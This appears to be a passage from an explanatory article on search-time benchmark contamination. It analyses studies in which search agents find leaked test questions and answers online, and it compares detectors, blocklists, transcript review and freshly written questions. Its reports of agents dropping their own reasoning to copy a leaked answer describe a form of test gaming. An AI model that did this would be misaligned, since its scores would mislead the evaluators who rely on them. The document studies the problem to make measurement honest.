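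The two sides mostly defend different claims. A score of 74.0% is good evidence that a system can answer factual questions with the help of its index, but it is no evidence that the model knows more facts. Leaderboards shouldn't rank it against scores obtained without retrieval.

A benchmark score can be misleading if the index was tailored to the test. When Fang and colleagues added all their other datasets to their version of Wikipedia, the SimpleQA score rose from 69.0% to 73.7%. When they instead added the non-Wikipedia pages that the annotators had linked to, it rose to 85.2%. They wanted to show what better web crawling could achieve, and the experiment is reasonable for that purpose. But 85.2% would be misleading as a benchmark result, because ordinary users can't supply a list of the pages that answer their questions.

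Even if Wikipedia is accepted as a source, a web page that reprints SimpleQA questions with their answers is still a leak. Fang and colleagues did not filter out such pages, which may have raised their scores somewhat. A suitable filter would remove pages that contain both a question and its answer in the benchmark's wording, and keep the encyclopedia articles.

People disagree about whether retrieving the textbook paragraph that an MMLU question was written from counts as leakage. The paragraph is fair to use if the benchmark is meant to test what a model can work out with retrieved documents, but it gives too much away if the benchmark is meant to test what the model has learned. An evaluator can report both scores, for example 67% with only the copied questions removed from the index and 64% with the source passages removed as well. Readers can then use the score that matches the claim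 they want to check.

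## When the index is the live web

Evaluators can check a private index for test questions because they have a copy of it. An agent that searches the live web during a test uses a search company's index, which the evaluator can't scan beforehand and which changes between runs. If someone posts a test question online, an agent tested the day before couldn't have found it, but one tested a month later might.

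The agent also writes its own queries. It may search for "yeast at 5 °C" and get an encyclopedia article, or paste in the whole question and get the teacher's page. Two agents using the same search engine, or two runs of the same agent, can therefore find different leaks. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that it is free of such leaks, so whoever publishes a score has to check the run that produced it.

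### Checking the addresses of retrieved pages

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. In May and June 2025, they tested three Perplexity search agents on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions. They logged the URL of every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any URL retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

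The contamination rate was about 3.4% on HLE for all three agents, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and submitted that instead. On HLE, two of the agents did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, one by over 10 percentage points and the other by over 20. On GPQA, the contaminated questions brought no advantage.

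Such comparisons can mislead if the contaminated questions are easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leaks added roughly 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points to an HLE score. That is a small effect, but models near the top of a leaderboard can be about a point apart.

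The address check was crude. For HLE, it looked only for the letters "hle", so it would match a Hugging Face dataset about athletes and miss any copy outside Hugging Face. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, but this may only mean that their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

To look for leaks elsewhere, the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but stayed well above the scores without search. The fall may be due to the removal of later copies and discussions of the questions, but the filter would also have removed useful pages unrelated to the benchmark. It relied on the dates in Perplexity's own records and may have let undated pages through.

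### Looking for answers in the page text

An address on Hugging Face doesn't show that the agent saw the answer there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published in June 2026, therefore looks at the text of the pages as well. Its researchers gave 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks to Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every query, page and reasoning step. They used a separate detector for each of their three levels of leak:

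- **Benchmark metadata:** a list of patterns flags suspicious addresses in the search results, such as dataset sites, exam-preparation sites and the names of benchmarks.
- **Question context:** a program finds the longest run of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's. The definition of this level includes the passage a question was written from, but a detector that compares wording will miss most such passages.
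- **Explicit answer:** a language model judges whether the page contains long verbatim parts of the question together with the correct answer. It has to reject similar questions with, for example, a different patient age.

The first detector uses very broad patterns, including the words "test", "question" and "quiz", so an ordinary page about blood tests could count as a metadata leak.

The researchers checked the third detector by hand, turn by turn, where a turn is one step in which the agent reasons and then searches or opens a page. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, about 95% of the 39 flagged turns contained a leaked answer. The researchers didn't look for leaks that the detector had missed there. On 160 questions from Medbullets, a set of practice questions for the same exam, precision was 100% and recall was 83%. The recall figure is based on at most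 12 real leaks, because the detector flagged only 10 turns in all of Medbullets.

These are the results by question. The last two columns compare accuracy on questions with and without a flagged address:

| Benchmark | Questions | Flagged address | Leaked answer | Accuracy without flagged address | Accuracy with flagged address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
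| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |

### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

The study reports that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4 points. This figure seems to come from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions without a flagged address.

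The leaked answers that the judge found can't account for all 4 points. It found them for only three of the 149 questions, so they added at most 2.0 points, even if the agent would otherwise have got all three wrong. The rest would have to come from flagged addresses that led to no answer, leaks that the judge missed, or chance. Chance is a plausible explanation because the agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with a flagged address and 16 of the 77 without one, a gap of 8.4 points with a standard error of about 7.1.

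The researchers assume that the questions they compare are equally hard, but their own results suggest otherwise. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored 4 to 5 points lower on questions where a flagged address appeared in the search results. Both gaps are about 2.6 standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. The flagged addresses themselves are unlikely to have lowered the scores. More plausibly, the agent ran more searches on hard questions, which gave it more chances to encounter a flagged address.

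On MedXpertQA, accuracy is instead 7.3 points higher on the 994 questions with a flagged address, or about 73 extra correct answers. This gap is also hard to attribute to leaks, because the judge found a leaked answer for only 23 questions in the whole benchmark. The questions with and without a flagged address must differ in some other way.

MedMCQA probably has the more serious problem, because the agent found answers to 24.3% of its questions. It got 94.9% of those right and 84.7% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, this 10.2-point gap would inflate the overall score by 0.243 × 10.2, or about 2.5 points. The true figure would be larger if the leaked questions were harder and smaller if they were easier. Rerunning the leaked questions with the leaking pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, would avoid the assumption of equal difficulty.

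### Many leaks and little inflation

Leaks added at most 2.7 points to the agent's MedQA score, since only 34 of the 1,273 questions had one. The study also compares the agent's predictions just before and just after it found an answer. Over 39 such turns on MedQA, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 89.7%. But the researchers counted a turn without a prediction as wrong, even if the agent was still working on the question, so the 7.7% doesn't show how well it would have done without the leak. With web search switched off, the same agent answered 89.0% of all MedQA questions correctly.

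The jump does show that the agent adopts an answer once it finds one. In one case it found the answer on the homework site Chegg, dropped its line of reasoning and went straight to a prediction. Some copies listed the answer options in a different order, which at first led the agent to choose the wrong letter. It often corrected this a turn or two later.

The researchers also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to commercial agents. For 60 of them, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search could have corrected at most three answers. The agent could therefore answer at least 57 of the 60 leaked questions correctly without the web, perhaps because its model had memorised some of them in training.

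As with leaks from a private index, weaker agents can gain more. An agent that knew only 60% of the answers could gain about 24 points from the same pages if the leaks were spread evenly over the questions. The leak rate measures how often an agent could have copied an answer. An evaluator needs a run without the leaks to learn how many of them affected the score.

### Blocklists and transcript review

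The easiest remedy is a blocklist of sites that the agent may not search or open. For a well-known benchmark, the list has to be long. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the 73-entry blocklist that the company used for HLE with web search. It covers Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, web archives, homework sites, code search engines, a translation service that could display a blocked page under another address, and individual blog posts and papers.

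The agent was also limited to opening addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had fetched, so it could not get around the list by constructing addresses itself.

A blocklist is easy to run, but blocking whole sites also removes useful pages, and a new copy of the benchmark stays reachable until someone finds and blocks it. Anthropic therefore had another model, Claude Opus 5, review every transcript for answers taken from HLE-specific sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong.

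If the evaluator has the resources, rerunning flagged questions with the leaking pages blocked is better than counting the answers as wrong, which can lower a score too much because the agent might have found the answer legitimately. When Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of long web searches with 1,266 questions, an improved detector flagged 11 answers from a team of agents. The company blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, a drop more than three times as large.

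Transcript review adds to the cost of an evaluation. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, the judge model cost $221, compared with $384 for running the main agent. Reviewers also need logs that outsiders rarely get. Gemini Deep Research, for example, returned the addresses it had visited and a summary, but not its full search path. Publishing complete logs also puts the test questions on new web pages that later agents can find.

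Few developers report such checks. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders read model documentation, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. In 21 of the documents, the model could acquire answers during the test. Only one of the 21 fully reported how the evaluators had controlled for this, and only 38% mentioned the subject at all. These percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed about whether the question applied to a document. Angulo and colleagues propose a form on which evaluators state, for each score, whether they controlled network access, removed answers from the test environment and reviewed transcripts. Evaluators can enter "unknown". Telling the model not to look up answers does not count as a control.

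### Fixed collections and restricted test sets

A fixed collection of documents restores the control that evaluators lose on the live web. All agents search the same texts, other researchers can repeat the test, and the evaluator can filter out test questions as in any private index. But someone has to assemble the collection and make sure it contains the evidence for every answer. The score also no longer measures how well an agent copes with the real web, with its dead links and changing search results.

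A selective collection can still contain leaks. The commercial agent Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from research articles in PubMed, the researchers counted leaks for 65 (their main text gives 78%). Whether these leaks are harmful is debatable. PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract with the question, so the agent partly found what other models are given anyway, but a published abstract may also state the conclusion.

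Restricting access to the test questions helps only as long as everyone with access cooperates. HLE and GPQA are behind an access form on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found open copies that other users had uploaded. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that dataset makers include so that model developers can recognise the text and exclude it from training. A test set that never leaves the evaluator's computers would be safer, but outsiders couldn't check its questions for errors, and an agent that pastes a question into a public search engine would still pass it on to another company.

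### Agents that search to confirm what they know

Removing every leaked page would not guarantee that a search test measures searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that some models can answer many BrowseComp questions without any tools. Given four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lowest of the six models tested, 20.4%. The paper doesn't attribute these results only to leaked test questions, because a model may have learned the facts from other training text.

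They then traced where the agents' queries came from, using BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed document collection that labels which documents support each answer. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When an agent retrieved a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This pattern is consistent with an agent guessing an answer and then searching for confirmation.

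In a further test, the researchers deleted all the supporting documents and left the search tool working:

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

They conclude that the agents used search mainly to confirm their guesses and lost their way when confirmation was missing. But some of the remaining documents look relevant without supporting the answer, and these may have misled the agents. An agent also scores zero here if it abandons a guess because it can't find evidence, though abandoning the guess may be sensible in ordinary use.

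Either way, removing leaked pages and rerunning a test can greatly overstate the effect of the leak. If the clean index also lacks the evidence for an answer, the score can fall below what the model achieves without search.

One remedy is to write new questions, as *LiveBrowseComp* does. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, such as a newly published software vulnerability. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores.

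People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the two benchmarks were about equally hard for them. This suggests that much of the models' drop comes from losing an advantage that people never had. Some of that advantage was knowledge from training, but some may have been leaked BrowseComp answers on the web, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

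Writing new questions is also the most laborious remedy. The question writers first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. For each new question, three other people tried to find the answer, and the developers dropped the question if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also checked that no older page gave the answer away. With 335 questions, the standard error is still about 2.7 points for a single run at 40% accuracy, so the gap of 1.7 points between the top two models is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

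The advantage is also temporary, because the developers have put the questions on Hugging Face, where search agents can find them, and future models will train on text from the same months.
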